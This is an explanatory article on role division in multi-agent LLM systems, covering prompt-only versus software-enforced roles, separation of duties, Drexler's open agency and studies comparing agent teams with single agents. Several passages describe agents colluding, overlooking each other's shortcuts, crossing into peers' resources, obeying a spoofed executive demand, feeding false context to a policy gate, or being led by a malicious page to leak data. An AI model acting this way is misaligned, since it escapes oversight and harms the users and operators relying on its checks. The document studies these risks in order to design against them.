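# Dividing roles among AI agents: planning, work, quality supervision, safety and rule-making

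## What a role is in a system of AI agents

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a common task and pass information to one another. In recent systems, each agent runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers often give the agents different jobs, called roles: one plans, several do the work, and another checks it. Companies divide work in a similar way, and for some of the same reasons. But unlike two employees, who are separate people with separate passwords, two agents in different roles may be the same model running twice with different instructions.

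### Agents and systems of agents

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software, which engineers call scaffolding, runs it in a loop. The model receives the task and a record of everything so far, then outputs an action, such as a web search or a file edit. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that not every program that uses a language model is an agent. For example, a mail filter that uses a model to sort each message into one of two folders is not an agent, because it has no such loop.

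Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define the loop formally. Their agent has a reasoning policy (the language model), a set of possible actions, a memory, and a decision function $\pi$ that maps the history $h_t$ of earlier actions and results to the next action $a_t$:

$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t, a_t, o_t)$$

Here $E$ is the environment, which returns an observation $o_t$, and $f$ appends the latest action and observation to the history. An agent system is $S = (A, E, C, \Omega)$, where $A$ is a set of agents that share the environment $E$, $C$ is a communication topology that determines which agents can exchange messages, and $\Omega$ is an orchestration policy that coordinates the agents.

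By this definition, an agent that criticises and rewrites its own draft is still one agent, because everything happens inside one loop. *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, similarly defines a multi-agent system as several model instances with separate conversation contexts, coordinated by code. Two instances of the same model therefore count as two agents if their contexts are separate.

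### The parts of a role

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a role is a short text file, so its parts are easy to see. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* documents the format, using "subagent" to mean an agent that a main agent calls on. One sample file sets up a code reviewer. Its body contains the instructions, a couple of sentences that tell the model to analyse the code and give specific feedback. Its header names the model, Claude Sonnet, and lists the tools, which let the agent open and search files. A file can also include a permission setting, which determines which uses of a tool need a human's approval. One agent may have to ask before each edit while another edits freely with the same tool.

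A role also includes what the agent can see. The reviewer works in its own context, separate from the conversation that led to the call, and returns only its result to the main agent. Two agents with the same instructions and tools can therefore reach different verdicts on the same code because only one of them has read the worker's explanation of it.

A role can consist of just a paragraph of text, because the file only has to include a name and a description. The agent uses the main agent's tools and model unless the file specifies others.

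### Roles in a prompt and roles in software

A prompt-only role consists only of text, so the agent keeps to its job as long as the model follows the instructions. In an enforced role, software outside the model limits what the agent can do, whatever the model produces. Prompt-only roles seem to be the usual case. *ATC* (2026), which proposes a checker for agents' messages, says that multi-agent systems usually express roles through prompts, workflow or memory and do not check each message against an executable contract.

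*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) gives a plain example of enforcement, a role named DataReader. Its pre-approved permissions contain no tool for writing or sending anything, so a faulty plan or a malicious prompt that orders a write gets nowhere. Tool lists are a blunt way to achieve this, though. An agent that can use the command line can change a database through it, even without an editing tool. Anthropic's example of a read-only database agent therefore adds a hook, a script that runs before each command and blocks any that contains a word such as INSERT, DELETE or DROP. (The script is an illustration, and a thin one. MERGE also changes data in many databases, and it is not on the list.)

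Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested how well a prompt alone keeps an agent to its permitted tools. The study used 507 tools modelled on real services, from payments to messaging, and 200 tasks designed to lead an agent to use a tool outside its domain. In one task, an analytics agent receives a message from someone who claims to be the chief financial officer and demands an urgent $5,000 refund. With no guidance, three models picked a forbidden tool in 48.5 to 68.5 percent of the tasks. With a prompt that listed every permitted tool and forbade the rest, the rate fell to 4.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B. When software removed the forbidden tools from the list before passing it to the model, the rate was zero.

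The zero follows from the design, since a model cannot call a tool that the software neither shows nor accepts. The figures for the prompt are the main finding, but they need some care because Uppala tested small models with a single prompt template, and the main test forced the model to pick a tool every time. In a separate run without that constraint, on requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool 99 percent of the time, so part of its 11.5 percent in the main test probably comes from being forced to pick one.

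Newer models may also keep to their roles better. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, put agents under competitive pressure on shared infrastructure where each had permission to touch the others' resources. Earlier models crossed into a peer's resources in 9 of 10 episodes, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in none of 100. This rate can change with the next model or a new prompt wording, so an auditor has to measure it each time. When software enforces the role, the auditor can read the configuration and test that software like any other.

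### Five roles in one software change

Suppose a shop's customer service team asks for a button that lets customers download old invoices, and agents take the change from request to release. A planning agent breaks the goal into subtasks and assigns them to worker agents, which carry them out. A quality supervisor checks whether the work is correct and complete, and can send it back. A safety agent checks whether a plan or action is permitted and harmless, regardless of the quality of the work. A legislative agent proposes, drafts or amends the rules that the other agents must follow. A handoff takes place each time one agent passes a task, result or summary to another.

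| Role | Receives | Produces | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | the request, a description of the code, the rules in force | subtasks, each with criteria for success | assign and reorder subtasks |
| Worker agent | one subtask and the files it concerns | changed code and a note on it | edit a separate copy of the code, run tests |
| Quality supervisor | the request, the criteria, the changed code | a pass or a list of faults | send work back |
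| Safety agent | the plan or proposed action, and the rules | permission, refusal or referral to a human | stop the change |
| Legislative agent | records of past faults, refusals and incidents | a draft rule | propose, while others adopt |

The quality supervisor and the safety agent are easy to confuse because both read the same code. Suppose the new page looks up an invoice by its number without checking who owns it. The button works and every test in the plan passes, so a supervisor that follows the criteria approves the change. But any customer can now read any other customer's bills, which the safety agent should catch. Conversely, a button that does nothing is harmless, so the supervisor has to catch it. It is also better for the supervisor to return faulty code than to repair it, because otherwise it ends up judging its own work.

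After this near miss, the legislative agent might draft a rule that every page showing customer records needs an ownership test. There is disagreement about how much further its powers should go. *AgentCity* (2026) lets agents legislate on budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds but leaves the rules for evaluating agents to humans. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes four kinds of management agent (registry, legislative, regulatory and codification), each restricted to its permitted operations by a contract in software. Under the stricter approach in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a policy engineer drafts the rules, two humans sign them, and the agents have no write access to the place where the rules are stored.

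Another component, the policy gate, is fixed software rather than an agent. It sits outside the model and allows, refuses or escalates each proposed action. At the end of the invoice case, the gate releases the code only if it finds a pass from the supervisor and permission from the safety agent. Agents cannot persuade the gate because it does not read arguments, but its verdicts depend on the information it receives. *The AAM/5C Model* warns that if an agent supplies false context, the gate will return a false verdict every time.

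### What other lists of roles leave out

The survey of agentic reasoning by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) also names five generic roles, but different ones: leader or coordinator, worker or executor, critic or evaluator, memory keeper, and communication facilitator. The leader corresponds to the planning agent but also settles conflicts between agents. The critic verifies correctness and looks for risks, so one agent handles both quality and safety. None of these roles includes writing rules. The communication facilitator comes closest because it defines the message formats and gating for communication between agents, but it doesn't define what agents may do.

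The omission is narrower than it looks, because Liu and colleagues do list separate safety roles for particular industries where the human profession already had them. Financial systems have risk managers and compliance officers alongside traders. The software roles include architects, developers, reviewers, build automation and release managers, and the release managers oversee safety protocols at deployment.

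*Role-based Cooperation*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has four roles: a planner, an assigner that hands out tasks, workers, and a creator that makes a new agent when no existing one fits. It has no quality, safety or rule-making role, although a related pattern covers agents that give feedback on one another's work. The creator also writes each new agent's instructions and supplies its resources, which gives it much of the power to define roles, and the pattern puts no check on that power. In the scheme of five roles, the planning agent or the legislative agent would hold this power, and a designer should decide which.

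The five roles exclude memory keeping and message handling because a shared file store and a fixed message format can often do those jobs without a model.

### Reasons for dividing roles

The most familiar reason for giving agents separate roles is specialised skill. According to Anthropic's guide, an agent with about twenty or more tools often struggles to choose the right one, and some instructions work poorly together in a single prompt, such as being patient with customers and strict about code. Separate agents can each have a short tool list and consistent instructions. "Skill" is a somewhat loose term for agents that run on the same model, because they differ only in their instructions, tools and reading material.

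Another reason to divide work among agents is that they can work in parallel. Anthropic's research product has a lead agent that splits a question into parts and assigns each part to a separate agent. The main benefit is broader research rather than speed, because the extra computation often makes the whole job take longer than it would with a single agent.

Dividing roles also lets agents check each other's work. A verifier needs the finished work and the criteria for success, but not the history of how the work was done, so little is lost in the handoff. Of the reasons for dividing roles, this one matters most for safety and depends most on the agents really being separate. Kim and colleagues found that whether any of these gains outweighs the overhead of coordination varies widely with the task.

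### Separation of duties, collusion and correlated error

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may complete a sensitive operation alone. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces it from accounting to modern catalogues of security controls, such as the one published by NIST, the US standards institute. In the invoice case, the rule means that the agent that writes the code cannot also release it. But if two agents can approve each other's requests, the arrangement amounts to self-approval, according to the same paper. The number of agents is therefore a poor test of separation. *AuthorityLens* (2026) instead looks for the smallest coalition, meaning the smallest set of agents whose combined permissions suffice for a given action. Adding a second agent with the same release rights as the first leaves the smallest coalition at one agent, while splitting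 the rights between them raises it to two.

Collusion is coordination between agents against the interests of the people they work for, or against the system's rules. If a worker and a supervisor agree to overlook each other's shortcuts, their roles are no longer separate in practice, even though each stays within its own permissions.

A correlated error is a mistake that several agents make without colluding, because they share a model, training data or information. If the worker takes "old invoices" to mean only last year's, a supervisor on the same model may well read the phrase the same way and approve the work. Claude Code has this risk by default because it runs subagents on the main agent's model unless someone chooses otherwise. Collusion and correlated errors can look identical in the logs, where both appear as a bad change with two approvals. They need different remedies, since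 cutting the channel between two agents hinders collusion but does not prevent correlated errors.

### Drexler's open agency model

The main statement of the idea in AI safety comes from Eric Drexler of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Drexler starts from the model assumed in much previous work, a single powerful agent that has its own goals, forms plans that humans may be unable to read, and acts on them. Humans then face an opponent that may be deceptive, and they may get only one chance to set its goals. What Drexler calls an open agency separates these functions. People give goals as prompts to several generative models, which produce competing plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans. Agents with bounded tasks, budgets and schedules carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while independent monitors watch the results and guide revisions.

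The proposers are planning agents, the implementers are workers, and the critics and monitors divide quality supervision and safety between them. No agent has the fifth role, rule-making. The system depends heavily on the critics' independence, since critics who colluded with the planners would approve anything.

Drexler bases his case on the structure of large tasks. Building a factory or developing a drug already requires several skills, coordinated over time, with someone accountable for each part. He thinks merging the planning, decisions, work and auditing into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks and would not really make things simpler. He has no objection to a single agent driving a car or playing a board game. He responds to the worry that plans might be unreadable by arguing that other components must be able to act on a plan, which forces it to be concrete, and that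 people can reject a plan that comes with a poor explanation.

The models in such a system don't have to be weak or narrow. As Drexler writes, "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The architecture describes roles and the relations between them, and a large, highly capable model could fill any or all of the roles. This makes the proposal compatible with stronger AI, but giving a model a role does not make it any less capable. Whatever safety the arrangement provides has to come from what each agent can see and do, and from who checks it.

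He later extended the model to what he calls role architectures, and asked why anyone should use roles if one model can do everything. He argues that when a model can fill every role, and even help design them, using roles adds very little work, so there is little reason to give up the transparency and points of control they provide. Each role handles a bounded episode with designated inputs and a set range of actions, preferably without memory of earlier episodes. Humans still choose between plans. Developers then need models that usually do roughly what people intend in particular tasks, and a structure that can withstand the occasional serious mistake.

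Drexler supports these claims with argument rather than experiments, and part of the argument is out of date. It treats language models as text generators with no lasting goals or memory, but the agents that now fill such roles use tools over many steps, and Claude Code lets a subagent keep a memory across sessions. Drexler also says similar roles may need only different prompts. That may be enough to get the work done, but the safety argument relies on agents keeping to a designated range of actions, and in Uppala's tests a prompt alone did not reliably keep any of the three models within such a range.

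## Deciding whether to divide the work

Dividing a task among agents takes extra computation and can lower the success rate, so a designer first needs to know the single-agent baseline, which is how well one agent does on the same task with the same tools and budget. Kim and colleagues have made the broadest comparison between teams of agents and this baseline, and several later papers build on or dispute their findings.

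### Five ways to organise the agents

The study covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method) and an architecture (a way of organising the agents). The nine models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and range from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The six benchmarks cover financial analysis, web research, office tasks, software repair, command-line work and crafting in the game Minecraft. Within each benchmark, every architecture had the same prompts and tools.

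| Architecture | How it works | Mean turns per task | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything in one loop | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Three agents work without contact, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator splits the task among three agents, then checks and combines their results | 27.7 | 46.3% |
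| Decentralised | Three agents debate directly with one another over three rounds | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message one another | 44.3 | 45.2% |

The orchestrator is both a planning agent and a quality supervisor. No architecture has a separate safety agent or legislative agent, so the experiment compares ways of coordinating agents rather than the full set of roles. On average, three of the four kinds of team did about as well as a single agent, and the fourth, made up of independent agents, did worse.

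Kim and colleagues report matching the computing budgets at a mean of 4,800 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) per trial. The matching looks loose, though. They cap the single agent at 10 iterations, but a centralised team can run up to 45 (three agents, each with three iterations in each of five rounds). Part of a team's gain may therefore come from extra computation.

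### Gains on financial analysis, losses on planning

The averages hide very large differences between tasks. The percentages in brackets give the change relative to the single agent.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
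| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft (Minecraft crafting) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

On the finance questions, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, then explored one thing at a time for five more turns without covering enough of the topic. A centralised team split the work into three parts that hardly depend on one another. One agent took regulation and news, another took filings and a third took the effects on operations, and the orchestrator merged what they found.

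But the independent agents, which exchanged no messages at all, also improved on the single agent by 57 percent. Most of the celebrated gain of 80.8 percent was therefore available without any coordination. (The benchmark grades answers against a rubric, so three answers joined together may also just cover more of it.)

Crafting is harder to divide usefully. A single agent made a wall from diorite, a kind of stone, by looking up the recipe and moving six blocks onto the crafting grid. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent's job was necessary. Each crafting step also changes what is available for the next, so an agent that works ahead may plan for a situation that no longer exists.

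### What coordination costs

A single agent keeps everything it has read and done in one record. When several agents share a task, each has only part of that record and has to summarize what it knows in messages to the others. The receiving agent then works without the details that the sender thought unimportant. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) bases this argument on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory, which implies that passing information through a message can lose some of it but cannot add any.

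The other cost is that the team splits its token budget. Every token that an agent spends on reading or writing messages is one it cannot spend on the task. Kim and colleagues measure coordination overhead as

$$O = \frac{T_{\text{team}} - T_{\text{single}}}{T_{\text{single}}} \times 100\%$$

where $T$ is the number of reasoning turns. The overhead was 58 percent for independent agents, 263 percent for decentralised teams, 285 percent for centralised ones and 515 percent for hybrids. It also grows faster than the team does. Their fitted curve is $T = 2.72(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$ for $n$ agents, which predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members.

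In the study's most quoted figures, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times in decentralised teams, 5.1 in hybrid teams and 4.4 under centralised coordination. Kim and colleagues define this trace-level error amplification as "how much extra computational work arises from inter-agent coordination failures", and estimate it from the tokens in execution traces, the logs of each agent's steps. The 17.2 figure therefore does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

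They have a separate, task-level factor for wrong answers:

$$A_e^{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}}, \qquad E = 1 - P$$

Here $P$ is the share of tasks solved. This factor is only about 1.1 to 1.3. The mean success rates above give 1.18 for independent agents (0.630 divided by 0.534) and 1.01 for centralised teams. An orchestrator that checks results before combining them does seem to limit errors, but the difference in final results is far smaller than the difference between the trace-level factors, 17.2 and 4.4. The trace-level factor also has only one value per architecture, which the analysis applies to all six benchmarks, and it did not significantly predict success once the equation included the other coordination measures.

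### The 45 percent ceiling

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45 percent of the tasks. They call this capability saturation. A strong single agent leaves few failures for a team to fix, but the team still has the full overhead of coordination.

The figure comes from a regression, an equation fitted to the success rates of all 260 configurations. The number of agents enters it in two places. By itself it has a coefficient of +0.040, and in combination with the single-agent baseline it has one of −0.236. The two effects cancel at

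$$P^*_{\text{single}} = \frac{0.040}{0.236} \approx 0.17$$

in standardised units, which they convert to a success rate of about 45 percent.

This threshold is less exact than it looks. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true value could be zero or negative. The −0.236 estimate is significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004) but not after a correction for the data coming from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The baseline's own coefficient is positive and remains clearly significant after the correction, but it shows that teams do well on tasks that one agent does well, which is hardly evidence that adding agents hurts. A strong baseline also helps less in architectures with high error amplification. This effect is smaller but remains significant after the correction, and it gives the ceiling some support.

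Kim and colleagues then checked the rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, using SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and it predicted the direction of the change in 15. However, each combination had only 20 tasks, and in five of the 15 successes the single agent and the best team differed by only one task. The check also compared the single agent with the best of the four teams, which a designer cannot identify in advance. In the full results for these two benchmarks, nine combinations have a baseline below 45 percent, and a designer who always chose the centralised team would have improved on the single agent in five of them.

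There is a statistical trap here as well, which Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, work out in detail. The gain from a team is its score minus the single agent's score. If the single agent gets lucky on a set of tasks, its baseline goes up and the apparent gain goes down, even if capability has no effect on the gain. When the true slope between capability and gain is $\beta$, a naive regression tends towards

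$$\lambda\beta - (1-\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in measured baselines that reflects real capability. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and no true effect, the analyst still finds a slope of −0.2.

Yang and Shi tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Their centralised team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that worked on the database and another that advised on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed their technical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points over the 12 combinations in their main analysis. The rule predicted a gain in the two combinations where the single agent's success rate was clearly below 45 percent, but the team lowered it from 32.7 to 19.3 percent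 in one and from 34.0 to 12.0 percent in the other. Without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

The researchers report a serious flaw in this team. The orchestrator was never given the technical descriptions of the tools it told the database agent to use, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's write orders exactly as issued. A fix raised this to 72 percent in a small trial, but the researchers didn't rerun the full experiment, so the result is mainly evidence against this design. The result also depended on which model played the simulated customer. With a different model in that role, the combination nearest 45 percent showed a 10-point gain for the team.

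Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle" in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the journal version of the original study. That seems about right, or perhaps slightly generous. A baseline well above the 45 percent threshold is a good reason to doubt that a team will help, but one below it only justifies running the comparison.

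### What the predictive equation can be used for

The full equation has a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373, meaning that its predictions accounted for about 37 percent of the variation in success rates. Kim and colleagues got this figure by fitting the equation to four-fifths of the configurations, predicting the remaining fifth, and repeating the process until they had predicted every configuration once. A much simpler equation, with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little to the forecast.

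The equation does better at ranking architectures. It picked the best of the five in 87 percent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 percent for a random choice and 54 percent for a model that uses capability alone. The ranking can still be correct if the predicted success rates are off by similar amounts across architectures.

In a January 2026 post about an earlier version with 180 configurations, Kim and colleagues described the 87 percent as applying to "unseen tasks". They qualified this in the later paper, noting that the held-out configurations came from the same benchmarks as the rest and that success rates on a benchmark not used to fit the equation remained difficult to predict. They also tried the equation on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, in web research. Its predictions favoured the hybrid team for all three, with a success rate of 56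 percent, but the hybrids achieved only 39 to 44 percent. For each model, a centralised or decentralised team did better.

The equation is useful for a first guess at the architecture when a task closely resembles one of the six benchmarks. It is not a sound basis for predicting the success rate, or for choosing an architecture for a new kind of task without testing it.

### Stronger single-agent baselines

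A team makes many model calls, so comparing it with one answer from one agent doesn't separate the benefit of coordination from the benefit of extra attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies for this problem. It found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and the study also reported a baseline with repeated samples, such as a majority vote over several answers from one model. The team's advantage disappeared against that stronger baseline in 53 of them. In one of the audited studies, five agents debated over 14 pairs of models and benchmarks. The debate was right 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 67.0 percent for a single answer and 74.7 percent for a simple vote over five answers.

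The paper also gives a way to work out how large the vote should be. If $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

separate answers, where $r$ is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With three agents, three rounds and $r = 0.5$, the fair comparison is a vote over 15 answers. To credit the team with a gain, the baseline must use at least as many resources as the team. To rule a gain out, it is enough that a baseline with no more resources does as well.

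Debate is also limited when every agent gets the same material. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that the agents' messages then contain no information about the answer beyond what was already in that material. The proof assumes a perfect reader, and real models do improve when they use more computation on the same text, so debate can still help. But other uses of that computation may help more. In the paper's experiment on exam questions, debate scored 1.5 points lower than voting with the same number of tokens.

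Several other results favour one agent. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts, when both had the same number of tokens for thinking. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), one agent played all the roles of a team in turn within a single conversation. It performed as well as the team at lower cost, because it could reuse the computation for text it had already read. This works when every role runs on the same model, because different models cannot share that computation. Mixing models does not always help either. In Kim and colleagues' trials, centralised teams with mixed models scored 12.6 points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes the computer scientist Diyi Yang as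 saying that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two share the work.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), multi-agent workflows averaged 0.89 on a puzzle about following directions, compared with 0.10 for the best single model. The single model had only one attempt, so the comparison has the weakness that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes, although closing a gap that large would take a lot of resampling. The same workflows gained nothing on four sliding-tile puzzles where every model working alone had scored zero, so a very low baseline does not guarantee a gain.

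*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports that performance kept rising up to 128 agents when the agents had no assigned jobs and shared findings through a common datastore. This challenges the idea that teams become unproductive after a few agents. The paper attributes the poor scaling of other teams to agents having to read an unlimited number of messages. If that is correct, a better way of communicating could avoid much of the coordination overhead. The result supports using more agents but not dividing them into roles, since the design owes part of its robustness to having no fixed jobs.

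### Four questions, in order

1. Can the task be decomposed? List the subtasks and what each needs from the others. The task is suitable for a team if several workers can start at once and finish without seeing one another's intermediate results. If each step changes the conditions for the next, one agent should keep the whole task. This question comes first because it costs almost nothing to answer and separates the largest gain in the study from the largest loss. The evidence isn't clean, since the finance benchmark also had a low baseline and the crafting benchmark a high one. Nor does the study offer a useful number for decomposability: its complexity score is 0.407 for finance and 0.419 for crafting, which had opposite results.

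2. How good is one agent already? Run it on real examples with the budget the team would have, including several attempts and a vote where the answers allow it. Twenty examples are too few, because the margin of error is then about 20 points either way. Yang and Shi ran 50 tasks three times each, which is a more sensible minimum. If the agent succeeds well over 45 percent of the time, a team needs some other justification.

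3. How many tools does the work need? Anthropic's advice to split up an agent that struggles with about twenty tools seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that coordination costs weigh more heavily on tasks with many tools. That finding also loses significance after the correction for six benchmarks, and on the office tasks, which had 16 tools, a decentralised team did slightly better than one agent. A long tool list is a good reason to divide the work only if different subtasks use different tools. The planning agent should still see the descriptions of all of them.

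4. Can anyone check the results? If a program can recognise a good answer cheaply, it is worth trying several attempts by one agent before building a team. If checking takes judgement, an orchestrator or a separate quality supervisor may be worth its cost. If there is no way to check the parts at all, a team mainly produces more unverified material for someone to combine.

### A market report and a workshop schedule

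Suppose a manufacturer wants a report on the German market for cargo bikes. The work divides into regulation, competitors, and prices and demand, and three workers could research these at the same time. They need only a few tools, mainly web search, company filings and a spreadsheet. Suppose also that a single agent gets 35 percent right on 50 earlier questions with known answers. This case resembles the finance benchmark, so a centralised team is worth testing.

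The manufacturer should test the team of agents against a single agent with the same token budget, and against three separate attempts merged into one report by a further model call. If the merged attempts do as well, the roles are unnecessary. If the team does better, the planning agent should define "cargo bike" and set the years covered before the workers start, or their figures won't be comparable. Someone can then check each figure against its source.

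Suppose a repair workshop has to schedule 40 jobs on two lifts and one paint booth. Moving one job into the booth delays another, which then misses its place on the lift. If three agents each plan part of the week, each works on a timetable that the others keep changing, and they have to tell each other about every change. The work fails the first question, so one agent should do it.

That remains true even if the single agent produces a valid schedule only 30 percent of the time. Under the 45 percent rule alone, the workshop would then use a team. But a short program can detect every double booking and missed deadline, so the workshop can have the agent write ten complete schedules and use the program to discard the faulty ones. If the attempts fail independently, the chance that at least one is valid is about 97 percent. The attempts will probably share some mistakes, so the real figure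 would be lower. If the firm opens a second workshop with its own equipment and staff, the two workshops' schedules don't affect each other, and two agents can write them in parallel.

The workshop may still want a second party to approve overtime or changes to customers' bookings. This separation of duties is meant to prevent unauthorised actions rather than to produce better schedules. These benchmarks measure only task success, so they can show how much an approval step reduces task success but not whether it makes the system safer.

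## Choosing the roles and deciding how far to fix them

A designer who uses several agents has to make them different from one another. The easiest way is to give each agent a persona, a line or two in the prompt describing who the model should be, such as an experienced security engineer. The designer can also give agents different tools and information, or run them on different models, including models with deliberately limited abilities. Of these methods, personas have the weakest supporting evidence.

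### Personas

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, tested job titles separately from instructions on how to do the job. They had GPT-4o-mini write machine-learning programs for five datasets and scored the programs' predictions. On a WiFi dataset, the F1 score (which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases) was 37.3 whether the prompt gave the model no role or called it a data scientist, a researcher, a data analyst or an engineer. On the three other classification datasets, the titles changed the score by at most half a point.

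Written instructions on how to approach the analysis had a far larger effect. They raised F1 from about 42 to at least 96 on a set of Yelp reviews, and from about 65 to 95 on another dataset. The same instructions without a job title scored 96.0 and 94.6, so nearly all of the gain came from the instructions alone. The experiment used one older model and ran each configuration once. Some of the Yelp scores were a perfect 100, which is hard to believe for star ratings and may mean the programs had access to the answers.

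Studies of personas on ordinary questions also found small or mixed effects. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in a persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared 38 expert roles on 1,140 questions and found little overall difference in quality. The personas mainly changed the style of the answers, and they did best in advisory fields such as medicine and psychology. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested six models and found that personas lowered accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions in all four subject categories. On open-ended tasks, personas helped with writing and extracting information but hurt coding.

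It is also hard to guess which persona will work. *One Model, Many Minds* (2026) reports that a doctor role did best on medical exam questions, as one would expect, but a teacher or a sceptic beat the matching expert on several other tasks. The best role often changed from one model to another.

### Different tools, information and models

Orogat and colleagues also gave the agent a tool that reported each data column's type, number of distinct values and number of missing entries. When the agent had no job title, the tool raised its WiFi score from 37.3 to 62.0 but lowered its score on a dataset of IT jobs from 35.0 to 25.6. Their explanation is that the tool helps when the agent doesn't know the data, but not when it lacks a good method. More information therefore does not always help, and a designer should be able to say what each agent needs its tools for.

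Training a separate model for each role can produce much stronger specialisation. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to solve path-planning puzzles together in different roles. The pair solved 96 percent of the puzzles, compared with 5 percent for a single untrained agent. When the two copies swapped roles, success fell to 6 percent. *Multi²* (2026) gave each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared model, and this consistently beat one adapter shared by every role. Both results come from small models in simulated environments, and they don't show that a large general model needs such training.

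### Specialists with limited capability

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* that designers should deliberately limit what each agent can do. They call an agent bounded relative to a set of goals if limits on its information, architecture, resources or available actions stop it from achieving all of those goals perfectly or without cost. A bounded agent can still be excellent at its own job. A calculator, for example, is practically perfect at arithmetic but cannot prove a theorem.

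The bounds can be hard, such as a fixed computing budget or a ban on outside communication, or soft, such as a penalty for side effects. A bounded multi-agent system combines these specialists through interfaces that people can inspect, so that no component has enough capability, information and power to control the rest. In an office assistant, for example, no single agent should have access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication at once. Otherwise, instructions on a malicious page could cause that agent to send the data out.

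The main safety argument is that people can check a narrow component against a short contract more easily than they can check a general model against everything it might do. Hyland and colleagues also expect narrow agents to be less capable of scheming. They go further than Drexler, who was willing to put a highly capable model in every role if the structure limited what each could do.

The paper concedes that useful and dangerous abilities may be hard to separate, since planning, for instance, supports both. It responds that a designer can still separate knowledge from authority, and proposals from approval. But those are limits on permissions, which a designer can also impose on a strong model. The stricter proposal, limiting capability itself, needs methods that barely exist. The paper acknowledges that current theory doesn't identify which limits produce which abilities, and that the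 usual ways of shrinking a model aim to preserve its abilities. The case rests on argument and analogies with firms, markets and organisms rather than on experiments.

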